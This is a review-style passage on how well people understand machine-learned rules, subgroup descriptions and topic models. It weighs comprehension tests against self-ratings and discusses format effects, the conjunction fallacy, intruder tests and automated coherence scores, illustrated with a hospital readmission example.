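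Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. People who follow this instruction take longer on harder rules, so their time measures how much work a rule requires. The extra time matters little to a nurse applying a printed rule to one patient, and even with 40 patients, ten lines instead of two would add only about six minutes. But a reader who can't or won't spend the extra time will start to make mistakes.

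*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the longer report of the experiment, describes pilot studies in which accuracy fell sharply when the researchers set a time limit or asked for quick answers. As time ran out, people preferred to guess rather than miss the question. A hospital ward during a busy discharge round is probably more like the pilots than the main experiment.

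Readers also make more mistakes when they can no longer see the rule. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 340 people online to predict how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms. Some learned from a small decision tree that approximated the AI with two or three levels of questions. Others saw numerical weights for the features, or a mixture of tree and weights. Participants could see the explanation on some trials and worked from memory on others.

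People in the tree group predicted the AI correctly 79% of the time for mushrooms and 75% for wine when they could see the tree, but 64% for each from memory. Guessing would have given 50%. Having the explanation in view made no significant difference for people who had learned the weights. In a smaller think-aloud study, one student remembered a cut-off from the wrong part of the tree, and another couldn't recall which feature came next. A wrong turn in a tree can lead to the wrong answer, whereas people can still use a weight they remember only roughly.

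These scores understate how well people followed the tree, because the tree agreed with the AI on only 90% of the cases. If misreadings were equally likely whether or not the tree and the AI agreed, participants with the tree in view followed it about 86% of the time for mushrooms and 81% for wine. Some may have departed from it deliberately. Participants learned the AI's answer after each prediction, so they saw that the tree was sometimes wrong and may have stopped relying on it. Results were not significantly worse with three-level trees than with two-level trees.

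Rawshan and colleagues also asked people to change one feature so that the AI's answer would switch. For wine, 27% of attempts succeeded with the tree, compared with 44% with the weights. This is poor evidence of how well people read rules, because a person could correctly move a feature past the tree's cut-off without passing the AI's own, slightly different cut-off. People with the tree tended to make smaller changes, which made this more likely.

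All these figures describe people who had already shown they could read rules. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and kept 367, and nearly all of the others had failed practice questions. Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension check, almost as many as they kept. Such checks can be quite basic. One in *Editable XAI* (2026) shows a rule for who counts as old and asks whether a 35-year-old woman is young. Many of those who fail online may be hurrying to get paid, and a study of how complexity affects readers has good reason to leave them out. But a hospital can't exclude the nurses who would fail, so a researcher who wants to claim that nurses can follow a rule should report how many people failed the check and why.

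Other recent experiments are less informative because their questions were too easy or they included no comparison. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), participants saw models for loan decisions and online fraud as an equation or as one of three simplified rules, and said how a given condition would affect the prediction. Between 92% and 100% of answers were correct for every format, which left almost no room for differences between formats. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people used a single decision tree four times to work out what a program playing the video game Ms. Pac-Man would do, so the experiment can't show whether a shorter tree or another format would have been easier.

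### Tables, trees and aligned columns

The same rules can be written in different formats. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared four: decision tables, trees, ordinary if-then rules and "oblique" rules. A decision table lists combinations of conditions in a grid, with the outcome for each. Oblique rules apply conditions to a weighted sum of several features instead of to one feature at a time. People who used tables answered more accurately, quickly and confidently, and they also preferred tables in a vote afterwards.

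In other experiments, different formats worked best. In their review of this work in *Visualizing Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) describe one study of investment decisions in which trees did better than tables. In another, people who had to find the conditions for a given action did best with indented if-then-else text. The best format is hard to name without knowing the task, and a subgroup description that works well for checking one patient may work badly for comparing several groups.

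Some researchers choose between formats without testing any readers. Chiu argues that rule sets are more interpretable than trees because any tree can be rewritten as a rule set of limited size, but not every rule set can be rewritten as a tree of limited size. A limit on complexity therefore excludes fewer useful descriptions when they are written as rule sets. This is a good reason to have an algorithm search among rule sets, but it concerns what they can express and is not evidence that people find them easier to read.

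The best-controlled experiment on format changed only how the rules were displayed. In *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) showed 338 people online the same 18 rules, each with up to three conditions. One group saw ordinary lines of text, in which a feature can appear anywhere in a line. The other groups saw a grid with one column for each feature, and the conditions appeared as words, small coloured graphics or both.

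Participants answered questions such as which outcome was most common among the rules that matched a person with high calcium. This took over 40 seconds on average with ordinary text and about 19 seconds less with columns. When the question gave an outcome and asked for the typical value of a feature, the columns shortened the time by 7 to 11 seconds. Replacing words with graphics made little further difference. Accuracy was high with every layout, and none of the grids changed it by more than three percentage points. However, the researchers excluded people who took longer than about 100 seconds per question, some of whom may have been struggling with the rules.

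The rules came from data on diabetes, and the original features included age and body mass index. In a pilot study, participants could guess the right answers from what they knew about diabetes, with little need to look at the rules, so the researchers renamed the features after minerals such as calcium. The hospital rule would raise the same problem, because most people would guess that an 80-year-old who lives alone is at risk of readmission, whether or not they had understood the rule.

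### Why some combinations are harder than others

Psychologists studied a related question long before anyone tested machine-learned rules. In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins had people learn to sort eight objects, which differed in three features such as size, colour and shape, into two groups of four. People learned fastest when a single feature decided the group, and slowest when they had to consider all three for every object. Lage and colleagues note that in 2000 Jacob Feldman tested a much wider range of categories and found that difficulty rose with a category's "Boolean complexity", the length of the shortest logical formula that picks out the category, counted in mentions of features.

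Suppose the hospital finds two subgroups defined by the same two facts about a patient. One contains patients who live alone and go home on a Friday. The other contains patients for whom exactly one of those facts is true.

| Lives alone | Goes home on a Friday | "Both" | "One but not both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | In | Out |
| Yes | No | Out | In |
| No | Yes | Out | In |
| No | No | Out | Out |

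The formula for the "both" group is "alone AND Friday", which mentions two features. With only AND, OR and NOT, the shortest formula for the other group is "(alone AND NOT Friday) OR (Friday AND NOT alone)", which mentions features four times. Boolean complexity is therefore 2 for the first group and 4 for the second, although both depend on the same two facts.

The second group, "one but not both", takes more work because a reader always has to check both facts about a patient and remember the first result to know what the second one means. When she is checking for "both", she can stop as soon as she learns that a patient lives with family. If each fact is true of half the patients, independently of the other, she needs an average of 1.5 checks per patient for "both", compared with two for "one but not both".

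"Alone OR Friday" also has a complexity of 2, so on this theory it should be about as hard as "alone AND Friday". This agrees with the pilot studies by Lage and colleagues, who found no significant difference between terms joined by AND and terms joined by OR. But their verification questions never depended on the difference between "or" and "one but not both", so they didn't test the kind of combination that should be hard under this theory.

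Unlike people reading a written rule, Shepard's and Feldman's participants had to work out the category from examples without seeing the formula. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) reports that people who inferred rules from examples, 40 in one experiment and 220 in another, likewise did worse when the rules were more complex. People who were wrong often made the same mistake. These findings apply most directly to subgroups shown as a gallery of members. They also give a reason to expect that people will struggle with some combinations in written rules, but an experimenter would still have to measure this.

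### How far a count of conditions can be trusted

Researchers usually estimate readability by counting rules or conditions. Piltaver and colleagues warn that relying on such measures of complexity can lead to models so simple that they are neither accurate nor comprehensible.

The experiments give some support to using the number of conditions as a measure of how hard a rule is to follow. Rules with more lines take longer to read, and in Wang's study the two models with the most conditions were also the slowest to use. But format can easily matter more than length. Aligned columns nearly halved the reading time for some questions without removing any conditions, and defining a new concept made rules shorter but slower to use.

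The count also depends on how an algorithm writes a rule. Wang gives the example of people who are married or divorced and live in California, Texas, Arizona or Oregon. This is one rule with two conditions if a condition may contain several values, but eight rules with sixteen conditions in total if each condition may contain only one. Feldman avoids this problem by reducing the formula to its shortest form before counting, and researchers who want to compare rules by length should at least do the same.

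None of these experiments isolated the effect of the number of conditions in a single rule, which subgroup-discovery algorithms limit most often. Lage and colleagues varied the number of lines and the length of the conclusions, but not the number of conditions, because people could quickly skim those for the relevant words. So it is unknown how much harder a rule with five conditions is than a rule with three. The extra conditions probably add a few seconds for someone who can see the rule and has time to read it. They could make the rule much harder for someone who has to remember it, and at some length a rule must become too hard for anyone.

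A length limit therefore makes sense as protection against rules with dozens of conditions, but it is a weak reason to prefer two conditions to three. In the hospital example, dropping the condition "discharged on a Friday" lowers the subgroup's readmission rate from 30% to 20%. A nurse who can check the day of discharge in a second or two gains very little from the shorter rule, and she no longer learns from it that Friday discharges stand out.

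## Why finding a rule plausible or clear is not the same as understanding it

A hospital could test whether its nurses understand the readmission rule, but asking for their opinions would be quicker. The rule is plausible to a nurse if she is willing to believe it, whether or not she can apply it. She states a preference if she picks which of two rules she would rather work with, and she rates her own understanding if she agrees that "I understand this rule". Only tested understanding, such as the share of new patients she sorts correctly, requires her to give right answers.

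People can understand a rule without finding it plausible. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) gives the example of a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, which anyone can apply but nobody would believe. People can also believe a rule that they have misread, as *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) warns.

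### Longer rules can be more convincing

Fürnkranz and colleagues paid people online to compare pairs of rules, usually a shorter and a longer one. The rules came from four datasets, and the two rules in a pair covered about the same number of cases. Under one short rule, a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise. Under the longer rule paired with it, a mushroom is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. Participants rated which rule was more plausible on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one rule to a strong preference for the other. The researchers told them they didn't have to check whether the rules were correct.

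| What the rules predicted | Rule pairs | Judgments per pair | Correlation between extra length and preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of traffic accidents in a country | 80 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Quality of living in a city | 36 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Rating of a film | 32 | 5 | −0.01 |
| Whether a mushroom is poisonous | 10 | 25 | 0.37 |

A positive correlation means that people tended to prefer the longer rule. The results were statistically significant for cities and mushrooms but not for the other two datasets, so people favoured longer rules on two datasets and shorter rules on none.

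The significance tests treated all 1,002 judgments as independent, although many participants made several and the mushroom result comes from only ten pairs. The preference for longer rules is therefore less certain than the tests suggest. But if short rules were generally more plausible, at least one of the four correlations should have been clearly negative, and none was.

Nobody in this experiment had to apply a rule, so the results can't show which rules people understood better. Lage and colleagues found that longer sets of rules take more time to use, and a rule could well be both slower to use and easier to believe.

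People can also have good reasons to prefer a longer description. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that "has a trunk" is enough to pick out an elephant but gives little information about what elephants are like. A list that adds their size, grey skin, tusks and big ears is more informative, even though it picks out the same animals.

### Why extra conditions convince people

One possible explanation is the conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous with a question about a woman called Linda. She is single, outspoken and bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination. They asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second answer. That answer can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

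The hospital's nurses could make the same mistake. Suppose a woman of 82 is readmitted after a weekend without food in the house. The nurses might think it more likely that she lives alone and went home on a Friday than that she lives alone, because the Friday discharge helps to explain what happened. Adding a condition with AND can make a story more convincing, but it can never add members to the group, because everyone who fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. In the hospital's records, 1,500 stays fit "aged 70 or over AND lives alone", and only 400 of them also fit "discharged on a Friday".

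Adding a condition can, however, raise the readmission rate, which here goes from 20% to 30%. A nurse who finds the longer rule more convincing is right if she means that patients who fit it are at greater risk, but wrong if she means that it accounts for more of the readmissions, since it covers 120 of them and the shorter rule covers 300. The participants in the experiment by Fürnkranz and colleagues judged whole if-then rules, so those who preferred longer ones weren't necessarily committing the conjunction fallacy.

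Some people may have misread the word "and". Kliegr and colleagues describe an experiment on the Linda question in which participants shaded a diagram to show what "and" meant to them. About a quarter shaded everyone in either category, not just those in both. Someone who reads the hospital rule this way will think that each added condition makes the subgroup larger.

To see how much this mattered, Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the comparison for cities and mushrooms with new screening questions. One of the two rules in each question had conditions that could not all be true at once, and participants had to prefer the other rule to pass. Among those who passed, the correlation between length and preference fell from 0.20 to −0.03 for cities, but only from 0.37 to 0.28 for mushrooms. Misreading "and" may therefore explain the preference for longer rules about cities, but probably not most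 of that preference for mushrooms. Even for cities the explanation is uncertain, because the new questions would also have removed careless participants.

The share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. In the original experiment, many people like them presumably passed, and their opinions about the rules counted as much as anyone else's.

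A single condition that seems relevant can also make a rule convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues asked other participants to rate how relevant each condition was to the outcome. Among rules about cities, people tended to prefer the one whose most relevant condition was rated higher (correlation 0.31). A longer rule has more chances to include such a condition, which could be another reason people sometimes prefer longer rules.

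### Why people overlook the size of a group

People also tend to pay too little attention to how many cases support a finding. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether a large or a small hospital would have more days on which over 60% of the babies born were boys. Only 22% correctly chose the small hospital. With 15 births a day, the small hospital would have about 55 such days a year by chance alone, while the large one, with 45 births a day, would have about 25.

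Fürnkranz and colleagues looked for the same neglect in judgments of rules about films. One rule predicted that English-language films are rated as bad, which was true of 518 out of 995, or 52%. The other covered only those released in 2010 and was right for 29 out of 55, or 53%. The one-point difference is negligible, since the margin of error on the second figure is about 13 points either way.

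When participants saw these numbers, they tended to prefer the rule that was right more often, with a correlation of 0.24. The number of films that supported a rule made no significant difference. In the version without the numbers, neither quantity was related to preference. These results come from one dataset with 160 judgments per version, but they agree with the older psychological research.

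Kliegr and colleagues recommend giving counts instead of percentages, because counts have reduced errors of judgment in other experiments. But the film rules already came with both, so adding counts may not be enough. Scores for subgroups, such as weighted relative accuracy, include the group's size to guard against flukes, and a reader who looks only at the rate loses that protection.

### Self-ratings and test scores in the same study

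A study can compare felt and tested understanding directly if it measures both in the same people. Waterschoot, Tintarev and colleagues (2025) did this in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, a study of software that recommends a restaurant to a group of friends. Each scenario showed how five friends had rated ten restaurants, with one friend's tastes differing from the rest. The software used one of three methods to choose:

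- **Additive:** the restaurant with the highest total rating.
- **Least misery:** the restaurant whose lowest rating is highest.
- **Approval voting:** the restaurant with the most ratings above 3.

Participants received no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or the sentence with a bar chart. Combining these with the three methods gave nine conditions, and the analysis covered 271 people, about 30 in each condition. After six practice scenarios, participants answered six test questions. Before and after the test, they also rated the statement "I can predict how the model will behave" and a similar one about understanding how it works.

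On average, participants answered 72% of the questions correctly and rated their understanding at 5.5 on a seven-point scale. On both measures, explanations made no significant difference, but the choice of method did. People tested significantly better on least misery than on approval voting, but they felt they understood the additive method significantly better than approval voting. A designer who wanted the most understandable method might therefore choose least misery from the test results and the additive method from the ratings. The disagreement is fairly mild, since approval voting did poorly on both measures.

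People taking the test correctly predicted the recommendation 73% to 81% of the time, depending on the explanation, but when they had to say what change would alter it, only 52% to 54% of their answers were right. The self-ratings could not have shown this gap because they didn't cover changes. Those ratings fell after the test, perhaps because people had discovered how much they didn't know.

### Whether people who feel they understand do better

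Group averages don't show whether the people who give high ratings also do well. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had 32 undergraduates predict the output of small neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative and people's incomes as high or low. The students rated explanations from five methods on a seven-point scale by how well each one showed the reasons for an output. They also predicted whether the output would change when the researchers altered the input.

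People's ratings of explanations did not reliably predict whether they would make correct predictions. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction, and the range for incomes was almost the same. These ranges are consistent with no relationship, but also with a useful one, since at the upper end people would be right about 20 percentage points more often with an explanation they rated 6 than with one they rated 2. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that they have not ruled out a link.

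The averages for each method are mixed too. LIME, which lists the features that contributed most to an output, had the highest ratings for both kinds of data. It was also the only method that clearly improved predictions about incomes, by 11 points. A method that compared each case with a typical example had the lowest ratings for incomes, but it improved predictions about altered inputs by almost 10 points across the two kinds of data.

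A later and larger experiment suggests that whether self-ratings match accuracy depends on how correct the explanation is. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. A highlight marked the part of the curve that mattered, but for three of the four groups the researchers had shifted it partly out of place. Self-ratings were related to accuracy only in the group with correct highlights. In the two groups with the worst highlights, nearly everyone was guessing, so there was little chance of finding a relationship. But in the group whose highlights were 85% correct, accuracy varied widely and still wasn't related to self-ratings. People using a real system usually can't tell how correct its explanations are, so researchers can't assume that self-ratings indicate accuracy.

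Even explanations without content can satisfy people. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people learn at what age someone should start claiming an American state pension. One group got reasons, for example that a person with a long life ahead should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another got empty explanations, such as that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most in the long run, and a third got no explanations.

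In a test afterwards, people given reasons missed the best age by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for those given empty explanations and 2.9 for those given none. The first two groups were about equally satisfied with the AI that gave the explanations, differing by at most half a point on a seven-point scale.

People who said that the explanations had helped them understand, or that the practice had prepared them well, did tend to make smaller errors, with correlations of about 0.3 and 0.4. However, participants gave these ratings after seeing their errors and earnings during the test, so they may simply have been reporting how well they had done.

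### Preferences that reverse with the task

People's preferences can also depend on what they are doing when the researcher asks. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared two ways of explaining a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a given level. One showed photographs of similar dishes, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

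In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers, a proxy task that stands in for making a real decision. They were right 64% of the time whether the explanations used photographs or ingredient lists, and 62% of them preferred the photographs. In the second experiment, people judged the food themselves with the AI's advice. Of the 65 who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, and 65% trusted the AI more when it provided them.

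In the second experiment, people preferred ingredient lists to photographs as explanations. But when the AI was wrong, they made the right decision 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% with photographs. When the AI was right, the difference was small. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the AI's recommendations did not differ significantly between the two explanations.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people making their own decisions often trusted the AI rather than make the effort to check the ingredients. In a follow-up, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the photographs. Having to talk may have made them examine the explanations more closely, as the first experiment had made its participants do.

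Photographs resemble a gallery of a subgroup's members, and an ingredient list is closer to a rule. A researcher who chose between these forms by asking people which they preferred could get opposite answers depending on the task. Results from tests of understanding also depend on the task, since accuracy in the prediction task did not indicate that photographs would help people catch the AI's errors.

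### When to collect ratings as well as test scores

Ratings are still useful, because people may refuse to use a description they don't believe or like. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected an algorithm's rules because they found them too short. A comprehension test would not have predicted this, since the experts could presumably have applied such short rules easily.

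Test questions can miss a reader's confusion. A nurse might sort every test patient correctly but say she isn't sure whether someone in sheltered housing "lives alone". If no test patient lived in sheltered housing, only her comment would reveal the problem. Guessing can also hide confusion. About 6 in 100 people who guess on four yes-or-no questions will get them all right, and some of them would admit to being unsure if asked.

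But low ratings don't always mean something is wrong with a description. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), people whose AI tool made them analyse the task first did better work but rated the AI as less helpful. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) suggests that telling people what an explanation covers can make them notice what it leaves out. They may then rate it as less complete because they understand it better.

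*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites an analysis of many usability studies in which ratings and measured performance generally correlated but could lead to contradictory conclusions. A study should therefore collect both if it claims that people will understand and use a description, or if it compares formats to decide which one to adopt. Ratings alone are enough to find out which of two equally well understood versions people prefer, and a test alone is enough to show that people can apply a description. The most worrying result is a high rating with a low test score, because a nurse who wrongly thinks she understands a rule has no reason to ask for help.

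The order of the questions also matters. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) asked people whether they would accept a recommendation before testing their comprehension, so that the test questions wouldn't draw attention to particular details. Self-ratings are most informative if researchers collect them before and after the test, without revealing the scores in between. The first rating shows how well people think they understand when nobody has tested them, which is the usual situation for a nurse reading a rule on a ward.

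## Whether people can see what the members of a group share

A nurse who is unsure about the hospital rule can reread its conditions. But when an algorithm shows a subgroup as a gallery of photographs or a list of typical words, the reader has to work out what, if anything, the members have in common. Coherence is the degree to which the members shown share one recognisable feature.

Researchers could measure coherence by asking people to name the shared feature, but then someone has to decide which names are right. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), 19 people described one group of image fragments with the word "human" or "person", and 8 used "face" or "head". Both answers could be right, so most experiments use tasks whose right answer the researchers already know.

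### Finding the one that does not belong

The best-known task is the intruder test, which Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, introduced for topic models. A topic model searches a collection of texts for recurring themes, called topics. Each topic gives every word a probability, and people usually see only the most probable words. The test has four steps:

1. Pick a topic at random and take its five most probable words.
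2. Add an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another. The second requirement stops people from spotting the intruder just because it is rare.
3. Shuffle the six words and ask several people which one does not belong.
4. Compare the share who pick the intruder with one in six, the share expected from guessing.

When asked which word doesn't belong in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple". They don't have to say that the others are animals, so nobody has to judge their wording. When the words have no clear connection, as in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", people can only guess.

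Eight people saw each list in the experiment. If all eight guessed at random, at least four would find the intruder only about 3% of the time, so even a small panel can usually tell a clear topic from a meaningless one. A score far below chance can also mean that people recognised a theme, but one of the topic's own words didn't fit it. One topic from the *New York Times* consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder because it didn't fit the political theme, although it belonged to the topic.

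Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics each. At the time, researchers usually judged topic models by statistical fit, meaning how well a model predicted the words of documents it wasn't trained on. The correlated topic model, which accounts for topics that tend to appear together, generally had the best fit, but people did worst on its topics. Overall, models with better fit tended to have lower intruder scores.

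The test itself may explain part of this result. Chang and colleagues point out that when topics are closely related, an intruder taken from one may almost belong in another. The correlated topic model may therefore have produced harder questions rather than less coherent topics. The experiment is still good evidence that measuring a model's fit can't replace testing it on people, but it is weaker evidence that improving the fit makes topics harder to understand, because it covers only 18 combinations of model, size and collection.

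Unlike subgroup discovery, topic models don't look for an unusual outcome. A slice has to stand out for its errors as well as its content, so its members may have less in common than a topic's words do.

### Why the choice of outsider matters

The intruder score depends on the outsider as well as on the members. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, measured how much this matters for images, using groups that two neural networks had formed without human labels. Participants saw ten members of a group and two new images, and chose which of the two belonged. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

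| Where the outsider came from | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Anywhere outside the group | 72% to 100% |
| The most similar other group | 55% to 75% |

Each range covers 14 sets of ten groups, which the researchers sorted by how closely they matched the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Many groups that matched no single category were still easy to recognise, with scores of 97% or more against random outsiders. This supports using such tests to evaluate groups that match no existing label.

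The groups in the second row may have been coherent despite their low scores. Laina and colleagues divided the images into 3,000 groups, three times the number of ImageNet categories, so one natural group could easily be split into several. Snow leopards, for instance, appeared in separate groups for portraits and full-body views. To check the method, the researchers also tested ImageNet's own categories, and people got 99% right with random outsiders. They didn't repeat this check with similar outsiders, so it is unclear what score a good group should get on the harder version.

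The choice of outsider depends on what the engineer needs to know. A random photograph is enough to test whether she can see that a slice contains racing cars. If she needs to know which racing cars the model fails on, the outsider should be a racing car that the model gets right. *CRAFT* (2022) is closer to this second test because it asked 73 people to find an outsider from a different group within the same image category.

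The number of items also affects scores. A person who guesses will be right 17% of the time with six items but 25% with four, the number used in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), which applied the test to passages of text. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare directly.

Careless participants pull scores towards chance, which can make groups look less coherent than they are. In *Scalable Models for Computing Hierarchies in Information Networks*, Shi and Weninger (2018) paid people online to find the intruder among document titles instead of words. They included some lists with obvious intruders and kept only the people who got at least 80% of those right, which left 13,165 of 31,494 judgments.

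### Automated scores for coherence

Testing people is slow and expensive, so developers of topic models adopted scores that a computer can calculate from word counts. A common one is normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. It measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance:

NPMI = log(observed share ÷ share expected by chance) ÷ −log(observed share)

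In an invented example, two words each occur in 1% of ten-word stretches of text. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.01% of stretches. If they occur together in 0.1%, their score is log 10 ÷ log 1,000, or about 0.33. Unrelated words score 0, and words that always occur together score 1. A topic's score is the average over all pairs of its top words.

Early studies found that NPMI roughly agreed with human judgments of the topic models then in use. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) checked whether this still held for newer models based on neural networks. They reviewed 40 papers that claimed such models produced more coherent topics and found that none had systematically tested the topics on people.

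They then ran their own experiment with one older model and two neural ones. Each model produced 50 topics from Wikipedia and 50 from the *New York Times*, and at least 15 people judged each topic in each task. D-VAE, one of the neural models, had clearly the best NPMI scores. People found the intruder about 70% to 80% of the time for every model, and somewhat more often for D-VAE than for the others. The older model did better when people rated how related the words were.

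To find out how often an automated score would mislead a developer, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two sets of 50 topics and treated them as the output of two models. In 30% to 48% of the cases where one set scored better, there was no meaningful difference in how well people found the intruders. In 19% to 45% of such cases, there was no meaningful difference in people's ratings. The percentages varied with the score and the texts used to calculate it.

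Rare words explain some of the disagreement. People said they knew most of the words in only 70% of cases for D-VAE, compared with over 90% for the other two models. D-VAE's intruder score rose considerably when the researchers removed answers from people who didn't know the words. But the automated scores still exaggerated the differences between models.

The intruder test can also underrate a topic. One *New York Times* topic included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "market" and "broker", and only 23% of people found the intruder. An editor at the newspaper would probably have recognised the property listings. A low score may mean that the participants lacked the background to see what the members shared. A study should therefore recruit people who know the material as well as the intended users do.

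In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) tested topics from a specialised subject. They ran six kinds of topic model on 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals and recruited ten philosophy students. Five of the students took an intruder test, in which they tried to pick out the one word that didn't belong with four words from the same topic. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

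The automated coherence score in this study was C_v, a relative of NPMI. A model called Top2Vec had the highest score, 0.72 to 0.80 depending on the number of topics, but the students did worst on it, finding 69% of the intruders. They found 90% for BERTopic, which had the second-lowest score, 0.52 to 0.62.

The researchers also checked whether the intruders were easier to spot for some models than for others. Students made slightly more mistakes when the intruder was close in meaning to the topic's words, but the ranking of the models stayed the same after correcting for this. With only five students per question, smaller differences between models are uncertain, but the gap between BERTopic and Top2Vec is large enough to take seriously.

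### Telling two groups apart

Even if every group is coherent, several may be nearly the same. Prouteau and colleagues therefore devised a second test, Topic Word Mixing, which the other five students took. Each question showed eight words, and the students had to say whether they saw one topic or two. Half the questions used the top eight words of one topic, and the rest used the top four words from each of two similar topics.

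Half the words were in bold. In a mixed list, the bold words all came from one of the two topics, and in a single-topic list, the researchers chose them at random. The students therefore only had to judge whether the bold and plain words belonged together, without first sorting the words into possible topics.

This time Top2Vec did best, although its intruders had been the hardest to find. Its topics were the easiest to tell apart, scoring 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and falsely reported mixtures. It also had the best automated score for diversity, which is the share of top words that are not repeats from another topic.

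The new test is harder to interpret than the intruder test. A student might answer "two" because a list really mixes two topics, or because a single topic is incoherent. Prouteau and colleagues acknowledge that the test probably measures both mixing and incoherence. The students also agreed with one another less, scoring 0.27 compared with 0.69 for the intruder test, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had deliberately mixed the most similar topics, so some disagreement was to be expected.

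A test like this could show whether a reader can distinguish two subgroups that an algorithm reports separately. If she can't, she might as well treat them as one.

### Whether a label fits

People who can spot an outsider may not be able to put the shared feature into words. Laina and colleagues tested this by replacing the ten example images with a short description written by a person. Accuracy was between 78% and 99%, similar to the results with examples and random outsiders. For the groups that matched ImageNet categories least well, descriptions raised accuracy from 72% to 84% when one network had formed the groups and lowered it from 90% to 78% when the other had. The researchers note that a phrase such as "low quality photo" can be clearer than a few examples, but that a description of a less coherent group may fit only some of its members.

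A label test directly measures whether a name fits. In *Automatically Inferring Gender Associations from Language*, Chang and McKeown (2019) looked for words that writers used unusually often about women or about men, in celebrity news and in student reviews of computer-science professors. An algorithm clustered the words and proposed labels for each cluster. All 25 words in one celebrity-news cluster, including "gown", "dress" and "skirt", were associated with women. The algorithm's first three labels for that cluster were "covering", "cloth covering" and "clothing".

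Participants saw a label and a single word, and said whether the word fell under the label. Some words came from the cluster and others were random words from the same collection of texts. The result is the difference between two rates:

label score = share of members that fit the label − share of outsiders that fit the label

Both rates are necessary. The label "thing" would fit every word in the clothing cluster but also many outsiders, while "skirt" would exclude nearly all outsiders but also most members.

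The baseline label for each cluster was the word closest to its centre, such as "blouse" for the clothing cluster.

| Label | Members that fit | Outsiders that fit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: the central word | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Algorithm's first choice | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Algorithm's second choice | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Algorithm's third choice | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
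| Algorithm's fourth choice | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.34 |

The paper's main text compares the baseline with the best label (0.65 inside and 0.04 outside), which was the algorithm's third choice. Someone using the method on new data would normally take the first choice, which was only slightly better than the baseline.

The third choice may also have come out ahead partly by luck. The test covered 15 clusters with three outsiders each, so the outside rates are based on 45 words. A rate of 0.04 is about two of those words, and 0.18 is about eight. Chang and McKeown report that the third choice's outside rate was significantly lower than that of every other label, but they chose the winner after seeing the results and would need new clusters to confirm that the third choice is generally best. "Clothing" is clearly a better name than "covering", but for a cluster of words such as "boyfriend" and "wife",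 the third choice, "relative", is not clearly better than the first, "lover".

Readers can also write the label themselves. In *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025), people read seven documents and 15 keywords from a topic, wrote a name for it, and then rated how well seven more documents fitted that name. The second set ranged from strong to weak members of the topic, so the test included borderline cases that an intruder test leaves out. *ProxAnn* also ran the test with language models in place of people.

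To check that the task was feasible, the researchers included groups based on Wikipedia's own categories. Agreement on which documents fitted these groups was 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For machine-made topics, agreement was 0.55 to 0.71 on Wikipedia articles and only 0.31 to 0.37 on summaries of bills in the US Congress. People tended to disagree about topics that were too broad or combined several themes.

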